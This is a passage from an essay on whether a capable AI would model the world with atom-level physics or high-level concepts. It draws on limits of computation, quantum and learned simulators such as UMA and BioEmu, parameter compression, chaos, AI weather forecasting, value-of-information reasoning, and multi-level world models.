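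Heat is a more immediate obstacle. Lloyd describes Rolf Landauer's result that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. At room temperature, that minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each atom update erased just one bit, simulating one second of the neighbour would release at least 2 × 10²² joules, roughly 30 times the energy the world's population uses in a year. A computer could in principle avoid releasing this heat, because Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can run on reversible operations, which erase nothing. No one has built a large computer that works this way.

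Simulating the whole world runs into a firmer limit. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd treats the universe as a physical system that can register only so many bits and can have performed only so many operations since it began. A computer inside the universe has only part of that capacity. Recording one atom's position and velocity at ordinary precision takes six 64-bit numbers, or 384 bits, so a computer that stores one bit per atom needs 384 atoms to describe one. Storing more bits in each atom does not remove the limit, because a complete description of the world would also have to include the states that store those bits.

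The same problem limits the simulation's speed. A computer that uses a thousandth of the world's energy can perform at most a thousandth of the operations that the world's energy allows. If the world performs all the operations it can, the computer needs at least a thousand times as long to reproduce them. To predict events before they happen, it would have to skip some operations, and the simulation would no longer be in full detail.

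A computer that simulated the whole world would also have to simulate itself. Suppose it is programmed to forecast whether a lamp will be on in a minute, and then to set the lamp to the opposite state. However fast the computer is, it cannot produce a correct forecast before the minute is up.

A capable AI therefore can't replace all its concepts with a complete physical model of itself and its surroundings. This limit doesn't rule out a very detailed simulation of one part, such as a molecule, a cornea or, with technology far beyond today's, one neighbour.

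### Quantum computers

Exact quantum simulation requires exponentially growing computing resources on ordinary computers. But Richard Feynman conjectured in 1982 that a quantum computer could simulate any local quantum system, and *Universal Quantum Simulators* (Lloyd, 1996) showed that he was right. "Local" means that each interaction involves only a few particles, even if they are far apart.

The method applies the interactions one at a time. A row of 300 particles in which each interacts with the next has 299 interactions. The quantum computer applies each in turn for a very short time, then repeats the sequence. This introduces a small error, because in reality the interactions all act at once, but shorter slices of time make the error as small as desired. According to *Quantum computers as universal quantum simulators* (2019), both the time and the memory then grow only as a power of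 the system's size. In the version in *Using Quantum Computers for Quantum Simulation* (2010), the number of operations is proportional to the number of interactions and to the square of the simulated time, and inversely proportional to the allowed error.

So 300 qubits can do a job whose starting state no ordinary computer could store. This removes one argument for premise 1, the claim that exact physics must always take exponentially more resources. But the computer still needs at least one qubit for every two-level particle it simulates, so a complete quantum simulation of the neighbour would take more qubits than she has atoms. Estimating an average also takes many runs, because each measurement gives one outcome and not the full list of 2ⁿ numbers.

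Existing quantum computers are a long way from this. De Raedt and colleagues report that a circuit for adding 4-bit numbers, with only ten layers of operations, succeeded 70 to 80 per cent of the time on one current chip. A 50-qubit adder needs 1,001 operations.

### Learned surrogates

Work on ordinary computers poses a more immediate challenge to premise 1. Over the past few years, researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the results of compute-intensive simulations using far less compute. These learned surrogates have sped up low-level modelling much more than better hardware alone would have in that time.

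Meta's UMA (Universal Models for Atoms) is a family of surrogates for density functional theory. Each model takes the positions and types of a set of atoms and predicts their energy, from which a program can derive the forces. Wood and colleagues trained the models on about 500 million atomic structures whose energies and forces others had already calculated. They say that such models reduce a calculation from hours to less than a second, and that computing time grows in proportion to the number of atoms rather than to the cube of that number.

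In March 2026 they added speeds for an updated small model on a single high-end graphics processor. The last column of the table shows how long it would take at these speeds to simulate one microsecond in femtosecond steps.

| Atoms | Steps per second | Time to simulate a microsecond |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53 | 7 months |
| 1,000 | 24 | 16 months |
| 10,000 | 1.3 | 24 years |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 320 years |

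At the speed in the bottom row, the processor makes about 10,000 atom updates per second. Simulating one second of the neighbour would take it about 2 × 10³¹ years. This is longer than the earlier estimate for a supercomputer because each real update takes far more than one operation. UMA has greatly reduced the computation needed for density functional theory on small groups of atoms, but simulating a person remains infeasible.

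Its accuracy varies by subject. Wood and colleagues list approximate targets for practical use, such as an error of 0.1 electronvolts in the energy with which a molecule sticks to a surface. The medium-sized model's average error was between 0.032 and 0.046 electronvolts on their catalyst tests, but about 0.294, nearly three times the target, for porous materials that capture carbon dioxide. The small and medium models also pass information only between atoms less than 6 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), so they treat a molecule that starts 7 ångströms from a catalyst as if the two did not interact.

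Speed per step can also mislead, because some simulations break down before they finish. *UniFFBench* (2025), which compares general-purpose surrogates of this kind with laboratory measurements, found that their speeds differed only about fourfold. The difference rose to more than 53-fold once it accounted for how many simulations ran to completion.

Microsoft's BioEmu saves work in another way, by generating a protein's typical shapes directly. A protein is a chain of amino acids that keeps changing shape, and biologists often want to know which shapes it takes and how often. To find out with molecular dynamics, they simulate the protein's motion for a very long time. BioEmu was trained partly on more than 200 milliseconds of such simulations. According to Zha and colleagues, it produces 1,000 shapes of a protein with 300 amino acids in less than an hour, while molecular dynamics can take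 days or weeks.

They tested it on 50 proteins that were not in its training data. For 39 of them, it largely agreed with molecular dynamics about which parts of the protein are flexible, and for 43 it gave similar distances between amino acids. It did worse when the answer depended on small differences in energy. It found both shapes in nine of ten proteins that change shape when they bind another molecule, but it favoured the bound shape even with no other molecule present, when the unbound shape should be more stable. It could not distinguish mutations that drive cancer from harmless ones in three proteins involved in the disease.

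Its makers report an accuracy of about 1 kilocalorie per mole. However, *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that this figure covers only two kinds of prediction, and neither includes how strongly a drug binds or how fast any process occurs.

The successor model, described in *BioEmu2* (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, 2026), can also predict motion. Given a starting arrangement of molecules and a length of time, it generates an arrangement they might have reached by then. A single jump of 5 microseconds replaces five billion one-femtosecond steps. In one experiment, the researchers simulated a floppy protein fragment called PUMA, which can fold into a groove on a larger protein. They generated 500 trajectories of 6.5 milliseconds each, more than three seconds of simulated time in total, and the fragment ended up in the groove in 78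 per cent of them.

Nearly all the simulations used to train BioEmu2 on motion lasted a microsecond or less, and the researchers say that its predictions about slower processes are only qualitative hypotheses until someone tests them. BioEmu2 also found only about half the shapes that molecular dynamics finds for proteins and protein complexes. For the shapes it did find, the average error was 0.7 to 1.2 kilocalories per mole, which at room temperature means that it typically gets a shape's frequency wrong by a factor of three to seven.

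### What the surrogates leave out

A defender of the argument can reply that these surrogates are themselves coarse-grained models. UMA keeps the atoms but drops the electrons, apart from their total charge and spin. The first BioEmu drops most of the atoms. *Seek and You Shall Fold* (2025) describes it as representing each amino acid by one position and one orientation. BioEmu2 restores every atom heavier than hydrogen but leaves out the surrounding water, the velocities and everything that happens between the start and end of a jump. *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space* (2026) describes BioEmu's outputs as learned approximations rather than direct physical simulations.

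BioEmu2 passes a rough test of closure. Gastegger and colleagues used it to simulate 100 nanoseconds either in one jump or in 100 jumps of a nanosecond each, and compared both with molecular dynamics on 78 molecular systems. Both were about equally accurate. The version with 100 jumps discards the water and velocities 100 times, so it should have done worse if they mattered much. The model sometimes settles faster than molecular dynamics, so the closure is only approximate.

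The reply is correct, and it shows that the savings come from dropping detail, as the argument implies. But it doesn't show that the most useful level of description will remain the one people use now. An atom is a coarse-grained description of electrons and a nucleus, though still a much lower-level concept than "person" or "door". If surrogates keep reducing the computation needed to model atoms, a capable system will have reason to use these models for more questions than people do, particularly questions about small things such as drugs, enzymes and materials.

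This method is hard to extend to a person because researchers can't generate the training data. UMA learned from density functional theory and BioEmu from molecular dynamics, both of which are slow but can be run on small systems. No one can run an atomic simulation of a person even once, let alone the millions of times needed to train a surrogate. Researchers could instead train a network on records of what people do, but it would then be learning from observations of whole people rather than from atomic simulations.

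## How much accuracy the extra detail adds

Premise 2 is that using a more detailed model instead of a high-level one makes answers to high-level questions only slightly more accurate. Ruthenis's comparison with Newton's laws is a good first test of this, because physicists know how inaccurate those laws are for a thrown ball.

### Improving on Newton

Suppose someone throws a 0.15-kilogram ball at 30 metres per second and an angle of 45 degrees. If we ignore the air, Newton's laws give a range of *v*²/*g* = 900 / 9.81, or about 92 metres.

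Special relativity changes this distance by a fraction of about *v*²/*c*², where *v* is the ball's speed and *c* is the speed of light. The fraction is (30 / 300,000,000)², or one part in 10¹⁴. Over 92 metres, the change is about 10⁻¹² metres, roughly a hundredth of the width of an atom. Quantum mechanics gives the ball a wavelength equal to Planck's constant divided by its momentum, which is 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ / 4.5, or about 1.5 × 10⁻³⁴ metres. An object shows wave behaviour only when it meets something about the size of its wavelength, and a proton is about 10¹⁹ times larger than the ball's wavelength.

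If the ball is the size of a baseball, the drag on it at launch is about three-quarters of its weight. Air resistance shortens the throw to roughly 60 metres, a correction some 30 trillion times larger than the relativistic one. To calculate this correction, we need the ball's width, the air's density and a drag coefficient of about 0.5, a measured number that summarises how a sphere disturbs the air around it. The next most useful thing to know would probably be the wind, which, like these other quantities, doesn't describe individual molecules.

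So the best way to improve a high-level model is often to add a high-level variable it left out. Learning that the neighbour's bicycle has a flat tyre would improve a forecast of her evening more than learning the position of any atom in the bicycle.

More fundamental physics helps when a question demands enough precision. Because of relativity, clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, and light travels 11 kilometres in that time. Engineers have to correct for this gain, which they do mainly by setting the satellite clocks to run slightly slower. That correction requires one number and no model of the clocks' atoms.

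### Averaging and noise

Detail often stops mattering because it averages out. A mole of gas has about 6 × 10²³ molecules, and on average half of them are in the left half of the box. The actual number varies from moment to moment by about 400 billion, which is about one part in a trillion of the expected number. When parts vary independently, the fractional variation in their total shrinks as one over the square root of the number of parts.

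By the same arithmetic, a thousand small corrections can largely cancel. Suppose each shifts the forecast of when the neighbour gets home by one minute. If the directions are random and independent, the total shift is typically about 32 minutes (the square root of 1,000), compared with nearly 17 hours if all the shifts are in the same direction.

Averaging fails when the parts influence one another. When bank customers decide separately how much cash to withdraw, the total stays steady, but in a bank run they copy each other and the total can jump. Even then, a forecaster would predict withdrawals better by finding out whether customers are panicking than by studying each customer's brain.

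Noise also removes detail before it reaches a distant observer. If ten people pass along a yes-or-no message and each accidentally reverses it 10 per cent of the time, the first person's report provides about 0.53 bits of information about the original message. The tenth person's provides about 0.008 bits and is right only 55 per cent of the time. But someone who received the message through a thousand separate such chains could take a majority vote and be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

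This explains Ruthenis's example of the door. Whether the door is open affects the paths of an enormous number of photons, so a person across the room receives many noisy copies of that information. The jitter of one atom affects very little of that light.

### Few parameters that matter

A model can also have many parameters (adjustable numbers) of which only a few combinations affect what we observe. In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013), Machta, Chachra and colleagues measured how this happens in two physical models. They point out that predicting how a superconductor behaves doesn't require string theory or any other theory of very high energies.

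Their method is to change a model's parameters slightly and ask how easily an observer could tell from data that they had changed. The Fisher information matrix records the answer. It has a row and a column for each parameter, and its entries are

*g*<sub>μν</sub> = −⟨∂² log *P*(*x*) / ∂θ<sub>μ</sub>∂θ<sub>ν</sub>⟩

where *P*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to an observation *x*, θ<sub>μ</sub> and θ<sub>ν</sub> are two of its parameters, and the angle brackets mean an average over possible observations. From the matrix, a standard calculation finds independent combinations of parameters and gives each a number, its eigenvalue. If one combination's eigenvalue is 10,000 times smaller than another's, measuring it takes about 10,000 times as much data, and the same small change to it affects the predictions 100 times less. Physicists call the influential combinations stiff and the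 others sloppy.

The simpler of the two models describes particles that hop at random along a row of sites. Seven parameters give the probabilities that a particle stays put or moves one, two or three sites to the left or right in one step. Machta and colleagues set all seven to 1/7 and started every particle at the same site. After one step, an observer can read each probability from where the particles are, so all seven parameters matter equally.

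After several steps a hierarchy develops. The most influential combination is the rate at which the total number of particles grows or shrinks, which would be zero if hopping conserved them. Next is the drift, the average movement in one direction, and then the diffusion constant, which sets how fast the particles spread out. The other four combinations describe finer features of the shape of the crowd, such as whether it is lopsided. For late times the researchers derive

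λ<sub>n</sub> ∼ *t*²(*Dt*/*N*²)<sup>−n−1/2</sup>

where λ<sub>n</sub> is the eigenvalue of combination *n* (counting from zero), *t* is the number of steps, *D* is the diffusion constant and *N* is the longest hop. Here *D* is 4 and *N* is 3. After 100 steps, each combination therefore has an eigenvalue about 44 times smaller than the one before it, if we ignore constant factors. After 10,000 steps the ratio is about 4,400.

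Suppose a second hopping rule has five equally likely outcomes: a particle stays put, moves one site left or right, or moves three sites left or right. After one step, an observer can easily tell this rule from the original because no particle is two sites from the start. But both rules have no drift and the same diffusion constant, so after 100 steps both produce nearly the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 20 sites. To tell them apart by the shape of the curve, an observer would need to track millions of particles.

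Averaging explains the hopping result but not the result for the other model, the Ising model of a magnet. This model is a grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, that tend to line up with those nearby. At a critical temperature, patches of aligned magnets appear at every size up to that of the grid, so the fluctuations do not average out. Machta and colleagues gave a 64-by-64 grid 13 parameters, which set the strength of an outside magnetic field and of the links between nearby magnets. They calculated the matrix from simulated samples using every magnet, then using half of them in a checkerboard pattern, and kept halving the number from there.

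Hiding magnets only discards information, so no eigenvalue could rise. The two that hardly fell correspond to the outside field and to how far the temperature is from its critical value. The rest shrank with each halving. The same two-parameter description also fits a liquid turning into a gas near its critical point, although a liquid's molecules have little in common with a magnet's atoms.

The researchers report similar hierarchies in models of radioactive decay, a neural network and a signalling pathway in cells, and cite earlier work that found such hierarchies in 17 models from systems biology. In some of these models the smallest eigenvalues are at least ten billion times smaller than the largest. This is good evidence that insensitivity to detail is common well beyond gases and magnets.

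However, it supports premise 2 only for questions about collective behaviour. All seven hopping probabilities matter for predicting where a particle will be after one step. In biology there is often no clear gap between the scale of the parts and the scale of the observations, and Machta and colleagues say that researchers then cannot derive the smaller model systematically, as physicists can. Researchers can establish that a few parameter combinations matter without having a simple theory of them.

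The result is also about compressing parameters, which *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes from compressing states, as the 15-number summary of the flock does. The exact angle between the bonds in a water molecule is a parameter, and a forecast of the neighbour's evening doesn't depend on it. But the forecast might depend on whether she remembers her dentist appointment, which is part of her state and could depend on a few connections between brain cells.

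### When small details compound

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so a detail can eventually determine the outcome. A forecast error that starts at ε grows to about ε*e*<sup>*t*/τ</sup> after a time *t*, where τ is the system's error-growth time. To forecast ten error-growth times further ahead with the same accuracy, we would have to reduce the starting error by a factor of *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. Measuring ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only 2.3 error-growth times. A more detailed model that starts from the same measurements doesn't reduce the starting error.

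Gas molecules are an extreme case. In ordinary air, a molecule travels about 200 times its own width between collisions, so each collision multiplies a small error in its direction by about 200. Ten collisions take less than two billionths of a second and multiply the error by about 10²³, so nobody will forecast a molecule's path for long. The pressure is still easy to predict, because it depends on the average of the collisions, not on which molecules collided.

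Weather is harder, because small differences can grow until they affect something people care about. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used optimisation to search for small changes to the starting conditions that would alter the path of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the simulation they found, the storm resembles Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the east coast of the United States in 2012. The simulated storm is deeper than Sandy, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. They found similar alternatives for four other Atlantic hurricanes.

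So the reader of 2022 was right that small details can compound, and premise 2 is false if it means that detail never affects high-level outcomes. But a forecaster can't use details they haven't measured, such as the small differences that would send a storm west, even with a model that could follow them. The practical alternative is to run an ensemble, which is many forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and report how often each outcome occurs. If 200 of 1,000 simulated storms reach the coast, the forecast is a 20 per cent chance of landfall.

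The objection succeeds when a small change in one part of a system has large effects and someone can measure or set that part. Sickle-cell disease results from a change to a single letter in the gene for one of the proteins in haemoglobin. A human genome has about three billion letters, but a laboratory can read that one, which helps to predict a person's health for decades. Computers are designed to amplify small differences. Changing the first bit of the eight-bit number 00000101 turns 5 into 133, and an engineer can inspect or set that bit. In both cases, a model that left out the small part would make large, avoidable errors.

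Low-level detail can improve a prediction only if it can be measured, even when small events have large effects. A Geiger counter turns the decay of one atom into an audible click, but according to standard quantum mechanics, no measurement of the atom beforehand would show when it will decay. The best available forecast is based on the half-life, which is the same for all atoms of that kind.

A person contains systems of every type. Most of the neighbour's molecular motion averages out, but a mutation or a small blood clot may not, and a medical test can find either. An AI with better instruments could measure more of these than people can. Premise 2 therefore weakens as measurement improves, although the AI needs a few well-chosen details, not a simulation of all her atoms.

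### Learned and physics-based weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is the best large test of whether a system needs to compute the physics to predict well. Physics-based models divide the atmosphere into cells and solve equations for the flow of air, heat and moisture between them. Learned models find patterns in decades of past weather. Many take the current state of the atmosphere, predict its state six hours later, and repeat from there.

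The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs what many meteorologists regard as the leading physics-based forecasting system. In February 2025 it began running a learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside it every day. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS was more accurate than the physics-based system on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, by up to 20 per cent, and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. A second version, introduced in May 2026, forecasts ocean wave height with errors about 10 per cent smaller than those of the latest physics-based system, according to ECMWF.

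Google DeepMind's current system, WeatherNext 3, produces hourly forecasts and uses recent satellite observations. dpa-AFX's *Google Unveils WeatherNext 3 AI Model For More Accurate Weather Forecasts* (2026) reports that the system outperformed the physics-based forecasts of both ECMWF and the US National Weather Service in tests of temperature, wind speed and humidity. These results still come largely from Google's own account.

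The company's cyclone model gives more direct evidence about the value of detail. It uses grid squares 28 kilometres across. ETV Bharat's *How Google DeepMind's Open-Source WeatherNext AI Gives Forecasters An Extra Day* (2026) describes this as about 100 times coarser than traditional high-resolution models. A cyclone's strength depends on processes near its core that are much smaller than one of these squares. Yet the model's three-day forecasts are about as reliable as older models' two-day forecasts. It produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, and forecasters use it to generate 1,000 scenarios for each storm. Researchers only partly understand why such a coarse model does so well. The large-scale pattern around a storm may already contain most of the usable information about its core.

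### Record-breaking weather

A learned model might do well on ordinary weather and fail on weather unlike anything in its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They used ERA5, an archive that reconstructs past weather by combining old observations with a physics-based model. They found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017 for each month of the year in each of 244,450 squares of land outside Antarctica. Most of the learned models had trained on those years. They then looked for later weather that broke these records, and in 2020 alone they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each square and time separately.

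The study compared three learned models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, HRES. Across all weather in 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors. But HRES did better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length, with the largest lead in forecasts of a few days or less. The same pattern appeared in 2018.

The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Their predictions were too low for heat records and too high for cold ones, as if a soft limit kept them near the most extreme values in the training data. HRES showed this pattern much less. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to its equations, which also apply to temperatures that have never occurred at a place.

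Results for unprecedented weather were mixed. In a later presentation, Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which learned models predicted cyclone tracks better than HRES but predicted cyclone intensity less accurately than operational physics-based forecasts. Learned models also forecast a severe North American winter storm in 2021 well, but did worse than HRES on that year's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest. Another learned model, FourCastNet, forecast tropical cyclones substantially better when its training data included such extreme storms.

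Several studies later in 2026 challenged these results, which had looked like a clear limit on learned models. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with three learned models on 708 sets of forecasts from 2022. The earlier study's lead author also worked on this one. The table converts its rates for heat records into numbers per 100 records that occurred.

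| Model | Records it forecast correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 53 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 18 |

HRES correctly forecast the most records, partly because it forecast far more than occurred. A test that uses only days when a record fell counts misses but not false alarms, so it favours a model that often predicts records. Biegert and colleagues also found HRES best by that test. By a measure that penalises false alarms more heavily than misses, it was the worst of the four models at longer forecast lengths. After adjusting for tendencies such as HRES's over-forecasting, they found that all four contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind.

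The learned models forecast few records because developers train many of them to minimise the average squared error, and the forecast that does this is the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose the local record is 40 °C, and tomorrow has a 30 per cent chance of reaching 42 °C and a 70 per cent chance of reaching 36 °C. The mean is 37.8 °C, so the model forecasts no record, even if it has estimated the chances correctly. A single run of a physics-based model simulates one possible outcome, so it will sometimes reach 42 °C.

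This does not explain all of the earlier result. To address false alarms, Zhang and colleagues also compared the models over a range of warning thresholds and on cases where both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES did better in both comparisons. However, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated each model's forecasts before scoring them and found GraphCast and Fuxi more informative than HRES in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds.

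A fairer comparison uses models that forecast probabilities. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two of Google DeepMind's earlier systems, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, with ECMWF's ensemble of physics-based forecasts. They scored each system's forecasts of heat over land in 2022 by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). For record heat forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble and GenCast 21 per cent better. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2.

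Much of that difference disappeared when the researchers applied a standard statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble. The corrected ensemble missed only 9 to 16 per cent of the records entirely, but its Brier score was still worse than those of the learned models. As with air resistance, adding a few high-level numbers greatly improved the model, in this case one that already contained a great deal of physics.

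Other tests of probabilistic models support the same conclusion. *Beyond the record* (2026) found that they outperformed leading physics-based systems for most of the variables and forecast lengths tested, even for values beyond local records. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them on 178 tropical cyclones. The two versions in operational use had a larger advantage over ECMWF's ensemble near cyclones than they did globally.

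The advantage of physics-based models on extremes was therefore much less general than it seemed in April 2026. But a local record is only a mild test for a model trained on weather from the whole world, because a temperature that has never occurred in London may be common in Madrid. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because similar weather had occurred elsewhere. The Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events* also attributes such successes to learning from other regions. Weather with no precedent anywhere would be a harder test, and physics-based models may still have the advantage there.

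### What the physics-based models leave out

HRES is itself a coarse-grained model. Its grid squares are about 11 kilometres across at the equator, so a layer of air 100 metres thick in one square contains about 3 × 10³⁵ molecules. The model replaces them with a few numbers, such as temperature, humidity and wind speed. When HRES did better on records, it used equations about these high-level quantities. Comparing HRES with a learned model shows how well each handles unfamiliar conditions, but neither has any information about molecules. No forecaster has tried to show that such information would help.

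The learned models also depend on the physics-based ones. ERA5 comes partly from a physics-based model, and AIFS starts each ensemble forecast from conditions that the physics-based system has estimated, according to ECMWF. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that adding physical constraints to AIFS substantially improved its forecasts of rain and snow. ECMWF aims to combine the strengths of the two approaches rather than replace physical modelling, according to its spring newsletter (ECMWF, 2026).

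More detail does improve local forecasts. WeatherNext 3 has a finer grid for conditions near the ground than many earlier learned models, and it trains partly on weather station readings. It can forecast temperature and humidity at any location using local geography, and its developers report significantly smaller errors than other global models at stations it had not trained on. The extra detail here is landscape features, which are far smaller than a weather system but still far larger than a molecule.

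## When a system should use low-level detail

A doctor treating the neighbour may need to know about one blood clot, while a courier with a parcel for her only needs to know whether she will be home. According to premise 3, a system can use low-level detail for a question like the doctor's and then return to its high-level model. To do this, it needs a way to tell when the detail is worth the computation.

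### The rule for choosing a level

A finer model is worth running when it is expected to improve a decision enough to justify the resources it uses. Under this rule, a more accurate forecast has no value if it doesn't change the decision.

Low-level detail tends to be worth more when the options are close in expected value. Suppose a successful delivery is worth 10 to the courier, a wasted trip loses 5, and a high-level model gives the neighbour a 90 per cent chance of being home at six. Going is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 on average. With a perfect forecast, the courier would go only if she was home, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. The forecast adds 0.5, so a model that costs more than that to run isn't worth using, even if it tracks every atom in her body. If her chance of being home were 40 per cent, going would be worth 1 and a perfect forecast 4, so the forecast would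 add 3.

In general, the value of the detail is

*V* = E[max<sub>a</sub> E(*U*<sub>a</sub> | *D*)] − max<sub>a</sub> E(*U*<sub>a</sub>)

where *U*<sub>a</sub> is the value of taking action *a*, *D* is whatever the finer model would reveal, and E means an average. The formula subtracts the value of choosing now from the average value of choosing after seeing *D*. *V* is never negative, because the courier can always ignore *D*.

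The limit of 0.5 came from the high-level model alone. This supports premise 3, since a system can sometimes decide that a simulation isn't worth running without running any of it. But the limit is correct only if the 90 per cent figure is correct and the courier has considered every action worth taking.

When there are many options, a system can use a coarse model to choose which ones to examine in detail. Suppose an engineer has 1,000,000 possible designs, a coarse model that uses 1 unit of computation per design, and a detailed simulation that uses 10,000. Screening all the designs with the coarse model takes 1,000,000 units, and simulating the best ten takes another 100,000, or 1.1 million in total. Simulating every design would take 10 billion units, about 9,000 times as much.

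### Maps with several levels

Such a system needs a world model that connects its levels. Eliezer Yudkowsky described one when discussing the problem of giving an AI a goal about diamonds. A realistic agent with limited computing power would know in principle that everything consists of atoms, but it would model an aeroplane as having wings, without listing their atoms. It would think about wings when doing aerodynamics, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclear physics when designing a reactor. Yudkowsky added that nobody had yet proposed a formalism for reasoning about probabilities with such a multi-level map, even for an agent with infinite computing power.

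Mathematicians already work this way. *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* points out that although the cosine function ultimately rests on the axioms of set theory, nobody doing trigonometry thinks about those axioms. They treat the cosine as an object with its own properties.

Researchers have since proposed parts of a formalism. State Space Compression scores one summary of a system against another, but it does not cover how an agent should move between several summaries it keeps at once. In 2017 Paul Rubenstein and colleagues set out conditions for two causal models of the same system, one detailed and one coarse, to be consistent about the effects of actions. Acting on the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same result as summarising first and then taking the corresponding action in the coarse model. This extends closure from prediction to action, which an agent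 needs to plan at one level and act at another.

The most direct attempt to describe how such a map would work is Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda*, from 2025. Ruthenis wants to build a world model that people could read much as they read a large and unfamiliar computer program. It would have a hierarchy of levels, in which each higher-level variable holds the information that the variables below it share. Given the high-level state *H*, the low-level parts *X*₁ to *X*ₙ would then be independent of one another:

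*P*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ | *H*) = *P*(*X*₁ | *H*) × … × *P*(*X*ₙ | *H*)

If this holds, a system can examine one part in detail without modelling the others. In Ruthenis's example, a forecaster studying one company first works out the state of the whole economy, then what that state means for the company, and never models the other companies. The forecaster can repeat this step at a lower level to predict how a political event will affect an acquaintance with a particular job at the company.

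The equation also shows when looking at one part is not enough. If the company has only one supplier and that supplier's factory burns down, the state of the economy no longer includes everything the two companies share. The forecaster then has to add the supplier to the model or add a variable to *H*.

Ruthenis divides the work into three problems. The first is to learn an abstraction from examples of its parts, such as "biological cell" from many arrangements of molecules. Ruthenis considers the theory for this well developed. The second is to recognise a familiar object when its parts have changed. A glider in the Game of Life is made of different cells as it moves across the grid, and the front page of a newspaper describes different events every day. Ruthenis has a conceptual account of this problem but no formal one. The third is to sort raw data into comparable examples, and work on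 this has barely begun.

These problems also depend on one another, because a system needs sorted examples to learn its abstractions but needs some abstractions to recognise which examples belong together. Ruthenis is encouraged that people build multi-level models with very limited working memory. That is good evidence that such models are possible, but Yudkowsky's complaint still largely holds, because no one has a complete method for building one.

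### Quantum mechanics where the bonds break

Chemists have used two-level models for half a century without a general theory of them. Martin Karplus, Michael Levitt and Arieh Warshel received the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing such models. Warshel and Levitt published a famous early example in 1976, a study of lysozyme, an enzyme that cuts sugar chains in bacterial cell walls.

An enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction, which usually takes place in a small pocket of a very large molecule. Bonds break and form in the pocket, and the classical models used in molecular dynamics usually treat bonds as permanent springs. Only quantum mechanics describes how the electrons rearrange. In the rest of the enzyme and the water around it, the bonds stay as they are, so a classical model is adequate. The mixed method therefore adds up three energies:

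*E* = *E*<sub>quantum</sub>(pocket) + *E*<sub>classical</sub>(surroundings) + *E*<sub>interaction</sub>

The interaction term includes the electric pull of the surroundings on the electrons in the pocket. Without this term, the calculation would describe the reaction in empty space, where it might be far slower.

Using quantum mechanics for only 100 atoms in a 10,000-atom system, and a classical model for the rest, would cut the computing time from more than a century to just over an hour. These figures follow from the earlier arithmetic for density functional theory.

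This is premise 3 in practice, but a person decides where the pocket ends. In 2016, Heather Kulik and colleagues tested how that decision affects results for an enzyme called catechol O-methyltransferase, using quantum regions of 64 to 940 atoms. When they added atoms in order of distance from the reaction, the results settled only at around 500 to 600 atoms. A better-chosen region of 200 to 300 atoms was enough, but choosing atoms by distance or a chemist's intuition would not have produced that region.

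Even 500 atoms would take only about five days by the same arithmetic, so the mixed method remains practical. Choosing which atoms to include is harder. Kulik and colleagues could identify the best ones only because they had already run the larger calculations.

### Tuning heavily used code

Software engineers face a similar choice. They write most programs in languages that hide the processor's individual instructions, and a compiler translates the programs into those instructions. Rewriting code by hand at a lower level is slow, so it is worthwhile mainly for kernels, which are short routines that run many times.

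AI systems now do some of this work. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that improves programs. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic test that scores it. Language models propose changes, and the system runs and scores the new versions. It stores the promising ones in a database and uses them to build the next prompts for the models.

AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models. This made the kernel, the routine that does the multiplication, 23 per cent faster and cut total training time by 1 per cent. If "23 per cent faster" means 1.23 times as much work per second, the kernel had taken up about 5 per cent of training time, since 0.053 × (1 − 1/1.23) is about 0.01. The same improvement to a kernel that took up 0.05 per cent of the time would have saved a hundredth as much. AlphaEvolve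 also made one version of FlashAttention, a widely used routine in language models, up to 32.5 per cent faster by changing instructions that engineers normally leave to the compiler.

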